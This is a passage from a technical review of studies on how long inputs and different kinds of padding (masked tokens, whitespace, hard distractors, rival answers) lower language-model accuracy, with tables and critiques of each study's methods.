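These models sometimes refused to copy the evidence from a long input, so the researchers did not test recitation on any of them. Only the Llama and Mistral results therefore support the claim that accuracy falls despite perfect retrieval.

### Hiding the padding from the model

Blank spaces still take up some of a model's attention, so in their last experiment on the cause of the loss, Du and colleagues masked the padding. The masked input differed from the unpadded one only in its position numbers. If the evidence occupies positions 1 to 200 and 30,000 masked tokens follow it, the question begins at position 30,201 instead of 201. Masking requires access to a model's internal workings, so they tested only Llama and Mistral.

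Accuracy fell in both models on all four tasks. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost 50.0 points on VarSum, 19.6 on GSM8K and 21.1 on MMLU. The table compares the losses from masked tokens with those from visible padding of the same length. The unpadded scores come from the essay experiment, and unpadded scores in the other experiments differ from these by up to 6.4 points.

| Model and task | Unpadded accuracy (%) | Essays between | Spaces between | Spaces in front | Masked between |
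|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 68.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
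| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

Masking the padding did not restore accuracy, so distraction from the evidence cannot be the only cause of the drop. Du and colleagues conclude that length lowers accuracy even when nothing distracts the model.

But masking seems to cause some problem of its own, at least in Llama. It removes whatever distraction the blank spaces still caused, so it should do no more harm than they did. Yet in Llama, it did more harm than blank spaces in the same place on all four tasks, though only slightly more on VarSum and MMLU. On GSM8K and HumanEval, it did more harm than the essays. Du and colleagues point out the HumanEval result, although they give the loss with blank spaces as 19.4 points in their text and 31.7 in their detailed results.

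### Does masking measure length?

In November 2026, Liu suggested that models may answer badly with masked padding because the input is strange, not because it is long. Language models learn from continuous text, where two related words may be 30,000 tokens apart but other tokens always fill the positions between them. Masked padding leaves a long run of empty positions, which a model never encounters in training.

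Liu first checked that the masking loss was real, using 1,000 MMLU questions and two other models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. As in the original experiment, a gap separated each question from its answer options. Liu created the gap by deleting the padding and raising the later position numbers by the number of tokens deleted, and confirmed on Llama that this was equivalent to masking. With a gap of 30,000 tokens, the models lost 11 to 18 points. With gaps of 7,500 tokens or more, Qwen lost 11.3 to 17.7 points, compared with 15.5 to 21.1 for the Llama model that Du and colleagues tested. Every loss was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.007), so the effect is not limited to one family of models.

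Liu found that masking the padding lowered accuracy on a simple retrieval task, in which the model has to look up a number. With 32,000 tokens of neutral padding left visible, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right number 96% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of padding. With the padding masked, it was right only 48% to 54% of the time. In Liu's main comparison, masking lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it at all.

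Liu also measured the loss in nats, a logarithmic unit, so that even changes too small to alter the answer could be measured. A loss of d nats multiplies the probability of the correct answer by e⁻ᵈ. The median loss was 0.004 nats with the padding visible, which barely changes the probability, and 1.20 nats with the padding masked, which cuts it to about 30% of its former value.

Du and colleagues are closer to this view than the title of their paper suggests. They link their results to earlier research that attributes the problem to a bias in the positions models are trained on. Both sides can therefore agree that position numbers cause the accuracy loss under masking, but they disagree about what that loss implies for ordinary long inputs, where text fills the gap between the evidence and the question. Liu's retrieval test shows that a model can do badly when the gap is empty and well when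 it is full, so a loss with an empty gap does not establish a loss with a full one.

The retrieval result also casts doubt on whether the models could still retrieve the evidence in the masked experiment. Du and colleagues report recitation scores only for the essays. If masking made Llama worse at finding the evidence, as it did with Qwen2.5-1.5B, some of the masked losses are retrieval failures, which the study set out to exclude.

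The objection has limits too, and Liu acknowledges most of them. The 46-point drop comes from one artificial task and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and no model in the retrieval experiments had more than 3 billion parameters. The effect also varies between models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, masking reduced performance by only 0.1 to 0.4 nats.

On MMLU, Liu compared masked and visible padding only at 4,096 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with visible neutral padding and 53.9% with masked padding. Masked padding again did more harm than visible padding, but by only 3.6 points. MMLU losses were larger at greater lengths, and Liu accepts that the position gap may not be their only cause.

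### How much of the finding survives

Liu recommends that anyone claiming an effect of length also test visible neutral text at the same positions. The MMLU essay experiment comes close to this, because the essays are ordinary prose unrelated to most of the questions. At 15,000 tokens, where both models could still copy the questions, Llama lost 20.0 points with visible essays and 15.5 with masking, while Mistral lost 16.9 and 11.0. Leaving the padding visible removed the loss in Liu's retrieval task but increased it on MMLU, so an empty gap in the positions can't fully explain the MMLU losses.

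Putting blank spaces in front provides a second check, since the evidence then sits next to the question with no gap. Llama still lost 19.4 points on MMLU. However, the spaces themselves may do harm, as Liu found them far more harmful to a small model than other neutral padding. Each version of the experiment thus has a different possible flaw: essays may distract the model, long runs of spaces are unusual text, and masking leaves a gap. The experiments do not rule out that these three flaws each lowered Llama's score by about 20 points on the same questions, though that would be something of a coincidence.

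A better test would put ordinary text in front of a complete problem. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, testing nine mostly newer models on GSM8K with other arithmetic problems and their solutions as padding. The models scored 86% to 100% with up to 64,000 tokens of padding, close to the 92% to 100% that five of them scored without it. But each condition had only 50 problems, so a loss of 7 or 8 points could easily go unnoticed. Llama and Mistral lost about that much on GSM8K with blank spaces in front of the problem.

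Zhang and colleagues also put the whole problem in the middle of neutral prose. At 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 30 points lower than it did with the problem at the end, while three of the other four models in this comparison stayed within 4 points. Visible neutral text can therefore greatly lower a small model's accuracy on a reasoning task, though in this case the model may have had trouble finding the problem.

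On tasks that require a model to use evidence, accuracy can fall as the input gets longer even when the model can recite that evidence. Llama and Mistral could copy MMLU questions from a long input almost perfectly, yet they answered many more of them wrong than with a short input, whether the padding was visible or masked. The masking experiment cannot establish whether length alone caused the drop. MMLU tests knowledge as much as reasoning, and the evidence from arithmetic is weaker. The finding does not extend to simple retrieval, where tens of thousands of tokens of visible neutral text barely lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy.

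## Which kinds of padding hurt most?

In retrieval tasks, the most harmful padding is text that offers another answer to the question. Tens of thousands of tokens of random words can leave accuracy almost unchanged, while the same amount of text with competing answers removes most of it. This pattern is weaker in reasoning tasks, where unrelated prose sometimes does as much harm as text on the question's topic.

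### Seven kinds of padding

The retrieval task in Liu's experiments hides one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and asks for the code. Seven kinds of padding could surround it:

- Copies of the evidence repeat the statement about the river word for word.
- Whitespace is a long run of blank spaces.
- A repeated sentence or random words, such as "The grass is green" many times over, fill the space with text that says nothing useful.
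- Unrelated prose is ordinary writing on another subject, such as a chapter of a novel.
- Text in the format of the evidence gives the same kind of fact about something else, such as the secret code of the garden.
- A hard distractor is a passage on the question's topic without the answer, such as an account of why the river has a secret code.
- A rival answer is a statement that the secret code of the river is some other number.

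From the repeated sentence onwards, each kind of padding is easier to mistake for the evidence than the one before. Copies of the evidence don't fit on this scale, because they look exactly like it but also agree with it.

### Random words and rival answers at the same length

Liu kept the input length and the position of the evidence fixed and changed only the surrounding text. The neutral padding was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96% to 100% of the time with 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of this padding. Three of the other four models did about as well at the lengths Liu tested, up to 4,000 tokens. The fourth, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91% at 2,048 tokens.

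The competing text consisted of statements in the same format as the evidence, each about a noun Liu drew at random from a list of 51. It reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to 11–21% at the same lengths. At 32,000 tokens, the median loss was 4.76 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct code to less than 1% of its former value.

Because the nouns were random, some statements gave the river a different code. Inputs of 2,048 tokens contained about three of these rival answers on average, and inputs of 32,768 tokens contained about 50. The rival answers caused most of the loss in accuracy. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 97% to 100% when there was no rival answer and 25% to 52% when there was at least one.

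The loss was 9 to 110 times as high on inputs with one or more rivals as on inputs with none. Liu describes this as the effect of a single rival, but the figures include inputs with several. One rival alone still has a large effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the mean loss was 0.03 nats with no rival, 1.37 with one and 3.45 with six or more.

However, part of this loss may come from an ambiguous question. Liu doesn't describe anything in the task that marks which of the river's codes is correct. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time with one rival code and 25% of the time with three, which is close to the 25% to 52% that the models scored. With 50 rivals, guessing would be right only 2% of the time, so at 32,000 tokens Qwen2.5-1.5B did better than chance. Its low accuracy doesn't mean that it failed to retrieve the evidence, because it may have retrieved several codes without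 any information to identify the correct one.

The losses in nats are larger than indecision alone would produce. A model that divided its confidence evenly among the correct code and n rivals would lose ln(n + 1) nats, which is 0.69 with one rival and 1.79 with five. Liu measured 1.37 with one rival and 3.26 with five. Losses that large would occur if the model often settled confidently on a wrong code.

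Rival answers can hurt accuracy even when a careful reader could rule them out. In Chroma's experiment, a sentence about a high-school classmate lowered accuracy even though the question was about a college classmate. So although ambiguity may explain much of the size of Liu's effect, it is not the only reason rival answers are harmful.

Statements about other nouns did very little damage. Liu inserted up to five statements that never mentioned the noun in the question, and the number inserted explained at most 0.3% of the variation in loss. But every competing input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a rival answer, so Liu's results can't show what effect text formatted like the evidence has in a long input without one.

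### Whitespace is not neutral

Du and colleagues used whitespace as "minimally distracting" padding, but Liu's results on MMLU suggest whitespace is a poor control. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without padding and 57.5% when neutral text brought the input to 4,096 tokens. With whitespace instead of neutral text, it scored 36.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so the whitespace removed about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing.

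The effect of whitespace depends on the length and the model. Liu found no accuracy loss from whitespace at 2,048 tokens. In Du and colleagues' tests, 30,000 blank spaces hardly affected GPT-4o but sharply lowered Claude's accuracy. The loss from whitespace therefore cannot be used to measure the effect of length alone.

Du and colleagues tested Llama and Mistral with 30,000 tokens of padding between the evidence and the question. Essays did more harm than whitespace in all eight combinations of model and task. Across the two studies, whitespace did more harm than neutral text but less than ordinary prose on tasks that require more than retrieval, although the studies used different models.

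### How many hard distractors does it take?

Search systems usually return passages on the question's topic rather than random words, but some of these passages don't contain the answer. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured how accuracy changes as on-topic passages without the answer take up more of a long input.

They placed one passage with the answer among many others of 100 to 150 tokens each, in random order. The hard distractors came from a keyword search of Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini checked that none of them gave the answer. The rest of the input was either one repeated sentence or random Wikipedia passages. Three of the question sets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, mostly ask for single facts, so they are close to retrieval tests. The fourth, HotpotQA, requires combining facts. Each result is based on 200 questions.

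The first hard distractors did far more than their share of the damage. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B answered 87.0% of Natural Questions correctly when the rest of the input was the repeated sentence. With hard distractors as 10% of the padding it scored 72.5%, and with nothing but hard distractors it scored 62.0%. Gao and colleagues summarise this as a drop ratio:

Drop ratio = [Acc(0%) − Acc(10%)] / [Acc(0%) − Acc(100%)] = (87.0 − 72.5) / (87.0 − 62.0) = 0.58.

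The first tenth of the hard distractors caused 58% of the loss. If every distractor did equal harm, it would have caused 10%. Gao and colleagues attribute the 58% to Qwen2.5-7B in their text, but their detailed results give 63% for that model, and 58% matches the figure for Llama.

The ratio varies widely. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the largest model in the study, it ranged from 22% on PopQA to 67% on HotpotQA when the repeated sentence filled the rest of the input. That model was much more robust overall, losing 12.5 to 21 points when hard distractors replaced all of the repeated text.

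The title's single drop of ink may make the amounts involved sound smaller than they are. Ten per cent of a 128,000-token input is about 100 passages, more than many search systems would pass to a model. One per cent is about ten passages. On Natural Questions, ten passages lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by only 1.5 points but the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B's by 20.5 points.

### Random passages can be almost as bad

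The same experiment shows that unrelated prose can also lower accuracy. At 128,000 tokens with no hard distractors, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.0% on TriviaQA when the padding was one repeated sentence and 42.5% when it was random Wikipedia passages. With hard distractors alone, it scored about 32%, so random passages caused most of the drop that hard distractors did.

Qwen3-Next-80B did almost as well with random passages as with the repeated sentence on the three single-fact sets, where the scores differed by at most 1.5 points. On HotpotQA, however, it scored 90.0% with the repeated sentence and 69.0% with random passages, no better than with hard distractors alone. Perhaps a real passage is easy to spot among thousands of copies of one sentence, while the model has to read random encyclopedia passages to rule them out. This would be harder on HotpotQA, where questions require more than one fact.

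Length had little effect on the largest model's accuracy when the padding was the repeated sentence. As the input grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B lost 1.5 points on Natural Questions, stayed level on TriviaQA and gained slightly on the other two sets. This extends Liu's finding about neutral text to a much larger model and a longer input. The smaller models lost more accuracy. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.2-1B fell from 76.0% to 55.5% and Qwen2.5-7B from 84.5% to 68.0%. Llama-3.1-8B lost at most 4 points on the single-fact sets, but it fell from 86.5% to 70.0% on HotpotQA.

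### Does a fixed ratio isolate length?

Gao and colleagues also tried to measure what they call the pure effect of context length by shortening inputs from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80% of the padding. Accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B rose as the inputs shrank, and the curves were similar at all three ratios. The researchers concluded that once an input contains a fair share of hard distractors, most of the recovery in accuracy comes from shortening the input.

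Shortening the input while keeping the ratio fixed also reduces the number of hard distractors, so the design does not isolate length. At a ratio of 80%, a 131,000-token input contains roughly 840 hard distractors, while a 27,000-token input contains about 170. The improvement could come from the shorter input, from having fewer hard distractors, or from both.

The study's detailed results allow a better comparison, between two inputs with about the same number of hard distractors. A 16,000-token input with 80% hard distractors and a 128,000-token input with 10% each contain about 12,800 tokens of them. The longer input differs only in having more copies of the repeated sentence. The table gives the average accuracy over the four question sets.

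| Model | 16,000 tokens, 80% hard | 128,000 tokens, 80% hard (same ratio) | 128,000 tokens, 10% hard (same number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.5 | 23.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9 | 64.1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9 | 30.8 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.1 | 79.4 | 87.5 |

Qwen3-Next-80B lost almost 8 points when the ratio of hard distractors stayed the same, but none when their number stayed the same. For that model, the added hard distractors caused the apparent effect of length. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B still lost 8 and 22 points with the number held constant, more than half of what they lost at a constant ratio. So the conclusion is partly right for the two models on which Gao and colleagues ran the shortening experiment, but it does not extend to the larger one.

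Here too, random passages do somewhat more harm than the repeated sentence. With random passages as padding, Qwen3-Next-80B gained 1 point on Natural Questions but lost 3 on PopQA and 6 on HotpotQA.

Another experiment, presented as a test of filtering, is a better test of length than the one with fixed ratios. It started with about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors and 105,000 tokens of random passages, then removed only random passages. Accuracy rose even though all the hard distractors remained. Down to 47,000 tokens, the gain was about the same as in a parallel experiment that removed only hard distractors. The results differed clearly only at 27,000 tokens, when the parallel experiment had almost no hard distractors left and gave higher accuracy. Even this experiment does not separate length from the content of random prose, which itself lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy.

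### Real passages at matched length

Two other studies from 2026 replaced hard distractors with less relevant text of about the same length. Both found that hard distractors do slightly more harm.

*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model reads passages supplied by a search system. Each question came with a 50-word excerpt that contained the answer. Adding 19 hard distractors, for a total of about 1,500 tokens, cut the share of exactly correct answers from 52.5% to 24.5% for Phi-2 and from 51.5% to 22.0% for Qwen.

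The researchers then replaced 15 of the 19 hard distractors with passages that ranked far lower in the search. Phi-2 recovered 6.0 of the 28 points it had lost, and Qwen recovered 4.5 of 29.5, a gain that was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Competition may explain more than the fifth of the loss that these gains suggest, because four hard distractors remained in the control. If the first few distractors do the most damage, as Gao and colleagues found at much greater lengths, replacing the other 15 would remove only a small part of the total effect.

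Exact matching also exaggerates the original loss. With all 19 hard distractors present, 70% of Phi-2's replies contained the correct answer but only 24.5% matched it exactly, so many of the supposed errors contained the correct answer along with extra words. When any reply containing the answer counted as correct, replacing the distractors raised Phi-2's score by 7.0 points and Qwen's by 9.0, and both gains were significant.

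Qwen's exact-match score did not recover at all with 80-word excerpts, but the hard distractors had lowered it only from 31.0% to 29.5%. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer excerpts preserve more of the context that supports the answer.

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on whole documents. Each of 270 questions came with its source document alone, or with two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages. The added documents were either hard distractors, which shared the source's topic, or random documents. The random documents were hard distractors for other questions, so they were similar in type and length.

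| Accuracy (%) | Source alone | 2 random | 2 hard | 4 random | 4 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Only GPT-5 mini did worse with hard distractors at both sizes, by 3.0 and 4.1 points, and the combined difference was significant (p = 0.016). Gemini did better with hard distractors when given four documents, as did Grok when given two. A difference of 4.1 points is 11 questions out of 270, and Luo and colleagues ran each condition once.

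The median input with hard distractors was also longer in characters, by 11% with two documents and 6% with four, which could account for part of a difference this small. Roughly half the questions require finding a stated fact, and the rest require combining information. The published accuracies do not separate the two, so *MUDDLE* can't show whether retrieval or reasoning suffered.

All these losses are far smaller than those in Liu's task. The *MUDDLE* documents were on topic, but the researchers had removed any that seemed to give the answer, and few of the rest probably contradicted the source. A document on the same subject is less likely to mislead a model than a sentence that answers the question with a different number.

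### The contrary result in FLenQA

FLenQA seems to show the opposite. In most of the models Levy and colleagues tested, book passages lowered accuracy more than paragraphs from other puzzles did.

The mild effect of the similar paragraphs fits Liu's results. These paragraphs never mentioned the people or things in the puzzle, so none of them gave a rival answer. A paragraph about the ages of two strangers is like a statement about the garden's secret code when the question is about the river. Liu found that such statements did almost no harm in inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, and FLenQA's longest inputs have about 3,000. The two studies agree that padding is not harmful just because it resembles the evidence.

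It is harder to explain why the book passages did more harm. Continuity may be part of the reason, because the key facts interrupted a continuous story, and in Chroma's tests models also did slightly worse with continuous text than with shuffled sentences. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the random Wikipedia passages that Gao and colleagues used were separate from one another and still greatly lowered some models' accuracy.

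The similar paragraphs may also have helped the models by indicating what kind of fact mattered. After ten comparisons of people's ages, a model can predict roughly what the question will be about. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found high accuracy on arithmetic problems padded with other solved problems, which fits this explanation but does not test it.

FLenQA counts it as an error when a model replies that the text lacks enough information. A long passage from a novel might prompt more such replies than a list of relevant-looking facts. If so, part of the difference in accuracy would come from models declining to answer more often rather than from worse reasoning.

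There is little evidence for any of these explanations of why padding from books does more harm. The result also may not apply to current models or to facts placed next to each other, because it comes from 2023 models and from tests that put the two facts at random points in the text.

### Unrelated text in reasoning tasks

Later results also suggest that the order depends on the task. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models with random documents, random chat histories or hard distractors written by a language model for each question. On MuSiQue and MultihopRAG, two of its tests that require combining facts from several documents, hard distractors did more harm than random documents in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 87.3% on MuSiQue without padding, 85.0% with a random document and 37.4% with a hard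 distractor.

The pattern was much weaker on AIME25, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Neither requires a supplied document to answer its questions. Random documents did more harm than hard distractors in 6 of the 14 combinations. Qwen3-4B scored 66.7% on GPQA without padding, 60.7% with a hard distractor and 39.9% with a random document.

Lee and colleagues do not report matching the lengths of the different kinds of padding, so some of these differences may come from length. But length alone is unlikely to explain why the most harmful kind of padding changes with the kind of task. When the model has to take its answer from a document, it can use a rival passage instead of the evidence, which is less of a risk when the problem is self-contained. *Reasoning Shift* also reports losses of 9% to 15% on olympiad mathematics in four recent models, under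 conditions that included placing a complete problem within a long input.

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* tested the effect of removing padding. It used BABILong, which scatters simple facts, such as who went to which room, through the text of books. The experiment kept every fact and removed only book prose until a quarter of the input was left. Accuracy rose from 19.6% to 27.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 32.5% to 42.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It barely changed for Claude Opus 4.7, at about 73%, or GPT-5.5, at about 94%. All four models did much worse when the experiment cut the same share of text from the middle regardless of content, because fewer than 1% of the shortened inputs still contained every fact.

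The paper explains the flat results for the two stronger models by saying that they were already scoring as high as they could. This is plausible for GPT-5.5 but not for Opus on harder questions. On questions that require two facts, Opus scored 90% with no book text, 40% with 32,000-token inputs, and 35% when those inputs were cut to a quarter of their length. Each group had only 20 questions, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that 8,000 tokens of book text and facts may be as difficult for Opus as 32,000. The average also understates the benefit of removing book text, because a quarter of the BABILong inputs had none.

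The same paper provides a rare test of irrelevant text in the same format as the evidence. Connections that could not affect the answer were removed from problems in Graphwalks, the network-tracing test, where inputs had a median length of about 68,000 tokens. Keeping only a quarter of the text did not significantly change any of the four models' scores, although 50 problems are too few to reveal a small change.

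There is less evidence about how truly neutral text affects reasoning. Liu's MMLU result covers one small model at 4,096 tokens, and the accuracy losses on HotpotQA when padded with the repeated sentence may come partly from failing to find the facts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) padded legal questions, around and between their parts, with sentences that contained no numbers, instructions or legal terms. It concluded that the sensitivity to padding seen in other fields seems to extend to law.

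### A tentative ranking

The table ranks the kinds of padding from most harmful (1) to least harmful, separately for retrieval and reasoning. No study compared all seven, so the order combines results from different models and lengths. An equals sign marks kinds that these results don't let us rank against each other. The reasoning column includes MMLU and programming, which require a model to use the evidence and not just repeat it. "Untested" means that none of these experiments isolated that kind of padding for that type of task.

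| Kind of padding | Retrieval | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Rival answers | 1. Accuracy of 11% to 21% in one small model, partly because the question is ambiguous | Untested |
| Hard distractors | 2. Large losses in small models, modest losses in larger ones | 1. Very harmful when the answer must come from documents, but often no worse than random text when the problem is self-contained |
| Unrelated prose | 3. Little effect on the largest model tested, large losses in some small ones | 2. Worse than whitespace in two small models, and worse than similar text in most models on FLenQA |
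| Whitespace | Untested | 3=. Ranges from almost no loss to a collapse, depending on the model |
| Text in the format of the evidence, without rivals | 4. Almost no loss up to 2,048 tokens; untested beyond that | 3=. Some loss on FLenQA, and no clear gain from removing it on Graphwalks |
| Copies of the evidence | Untested | 5=. Some loss by 3,000 tokens, but less than with irrelevant text in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
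| A repeated sentence or random words | 5. Almost no loss in most models, but a clear loss in some small ones | 5=. No clear loss on MMLU at 4,096 tokens in one small model; on HotpotQA between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, no loss in the largest model but 7 to 16.5 points in smaller ones |

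## At what lengths does the loss begin, and do newer models push it back?

Accuracy can begin to fall after a few hundred tokens or stay steady for hundreds of thousands, depending on the task, the added text and the model. The onset length is the shortest tested input at which accuracy is clearly below its level on the unpadded question, so it also depends on how large a loss must be to count. The strongest models of late 2026 retrieve information from almost a million tokens with few errors, but leading models from earlier that year still lost accuracy at much shorter lengths in tests that require reasoning.

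### A loss within the first 512 tokens

The loss begins earliest in a question-answering experiment by Dhara and Sheth. They tested GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on 200 questions from each of two sets. SQuAD asks for a phrase from a single passage, so it is close to a retrieval test, while HotpotQA requires the model to combine facts. They padded the inputs with 128-token pieces of passages from other questions in the same set. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

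| Exact answers (%) | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, HotpotQA | 57.5 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, HotpotQA | 50.5 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1, SQuAD | 63.5 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, SQuAD | 54.5 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 52.0 |

On HotpotQA, the first 256 tokens of padding lowered accuracy by 17.0 points for GPT-4.1 and 18.5 points for GPT-4.1 mini. The next 1,536 tokens lowered it by only another 10.0 and 6.0 points. The onset length is therefore 512 tokens for both models, though the loss may begin earlier, since that was the shortest padded input in the experiment.

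On SQuAD, the onset depends on how large a drop in accuracy counts as a loss. For GPT-4.1, the onset is 512 tokens with a threshold of 3 points and 2,048 tokens with a threshold of 5. With a threshold of 10, there is no onset in the tested range. GPT-4.1 mini never lost more than 2.5 points, which is five answers out of 200. Based on the scores, the loss on HotpotQA was about four times as large as on SQuAD for GPT-4.1 and ten times as large for GPT-4.1 mini, although the abstract describes it as nearly twice as large.

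Dhara and Sheth attribute the difference between the sets to the number of facts a question requires. Extending their assumption that the evidence receives attention in proportion to its share of the input, s tokens out of L, they suggest that the chance of selecting k facts correctly is roughly proportional to (s/L)ᵏ. This formula has no threshold, because success becomes less likely as soon as L exceeds s. It also predicts a much steeper fall than they measured. When the input grows from 256 to 2,048 tokens, s/L falls to one eighth of its earlier value, so even with k = 1, GPT-4.1's score on SQuAD would drop from 63.5% to about 8%. It actually dropped to 57.0%. They call the formula a crude approximation, and it is useful mainly as a reason to expect larger losses on questions that need more facts.

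The early onset on HotpotQA may have another cause, since the short passage may lack a fact needed to answer the question. A model without this fact can still guess from the few names in a 256-token passage, but every added passage gives it more names to choose from, so some of the loss could come from harder guessing. Repeating the experiment with all the necessary facts in the short passage would show whether it does.

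### Tokens or a share of the context window?

Developers often state a safe input length as a percentage of the context window. Windows have grown so quickly that a limit set as a percentage can differ greatly from one set in tokens. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026), a talk on how developers choose what to put in a model's input, showed windows of 32,000 tokens for Gemini 1.0 Pro, 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo and one million for Gemini 1.5 Pro. An input of 30,000 tokens would take up 94% of the first window, 23% of the second and 3% of the third.

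Expressing the length where the loss begins as a percentage of the context window makes sense if a model fails because it is approaching the longest input it can handle. Mistral's copying, for example, got worse near the end of its 32,000-token window. But GPT-4.1 accepts a million tokens, and its loss on HotpotQA appeared at 512 tokens, or 0.05% of the window, so the size of the window can hardly explain that loss.

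Users' estimates don't point to a stable percentage either. The forum commenter whom Willison quoted put the onset for Gemini 2.5 at around 100,000 tokens. Buntz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window*, mentions users of various Gemini models who noticed a decline after 15% to 20% of the window. Other users he mentions complained that Gemini 3 Pro lost track of information after 32,000 tokens, about 3% of its window. These users were doing different things with different texts, so the reports may all be accurate.

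### A claimed threshold at 43% of the window

Wang, Min and Zou (2026) give a much more precise figure in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*. They report that Qwen2.5-7B's performance collapses when the input reaches 43.2% of the model's 128,000-token window, or about 55,000 tokens. Its average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.556 at 40% of the window and 0.302 at 50%. They advise keeping inputs below 40%.

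The study combined 500 short SQuAD passages with 500 texts from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about whole books and film scripts, and gave the model each text at its natural length. Wang and colleagues reasonably wanted to avoid cutting texts, which can remove evidence, and padding them, which can disturb the model's attention. But the questions at 60,000 tokens are therefore about different texts from the questions at 40,000, and may be harder, so the design can't support their conclusion that length itself causes the collapse.

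The switch from SQuAD to NarrativeQA does not explain the drop, because the SQuAD passages are all in the shortest tenth of the window and the drop comes much later. But NarrativeQA includes both film scripts and books, and the scripts tend to be shorter, so the mix may change at around the same length as the scores. There are also few texts just below the supposed threshold. The NarrativeQA texts average 68.3% of the window with a standard deviation of 18.7 points, which suggests only a few dozen of the 500 are below 40%.

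Wang and colleagues looked for the peak before the collapse only between 30% and 60% of the window, so they would have missed a threshold at 10% or 80%. Their five detection methods gave results from 41.8% to 45.0%, and they treat this agreement as validation. But all five methods analysed the same scores, and four used the same filtering steps, so the agreement shows that the drop is easy to locate in these results, not that it would be in the same place with other books.

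Several of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. The SQuAD passages average 1,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of the context window, but the paper lists them at 5% to 10%. The average length of the NarrativeQA texts rises from 85,000 to 95,000 tokens after texts that were too long are removed, when it should fall. The paper also reports F1 scores of 0.512 to 0.598 in the stable region, although under its scoring rule any reply that contains the reference answer gets 1.0, so these must be averages over many questions. Averages vary much less than individual scores, which would explain the unusually large effect size of 8.2 standard deviations.

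The theoretical support has a similar problem. Qwen2.5-7B encodes position numbers as angles, and Wang and colleagues calculate that these angles repeat after about 62,800 tokens. Their formula puts the threshold at 0.4 to 0.5 times this distance, which is 25,000 to 31,000 tokens, or 19% to 24% of the window. But they compare their result with the full distance, which is 49% of the window, and report a close match.

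Even if the collapse is real, the study can't show that it depends on the percentage of the window filled. It tested one model with one window size, so a threshold at 43% of the window would look identical to a fixed threshold at 55,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also found a large loss in the same model at 32,000 tokens, well below the claimed threshold, when an arithmetic problem was in the middle of the input.

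### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

If accuracy stays level up to some input length and then collapses, a user can work safely below that length. If accuracy falls from the start, no length is safe, because every extra token reduces accuracy somewhat.

Wang and colleagues call a decline a cliff if it meets two conditions. The first uses the proportional loss between a length L and a slightly greater length L + ΔL, where I is the F1 score:

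D(L) = [I(L) − I(L + ΔL)] / I(L).

The definition requires this loss to exceed 30% and scores beyond that point to stay below half of their earlier level. It does not fix the size of the step ΔL, so a slow decline can also exceed 30% if the step is large enough.

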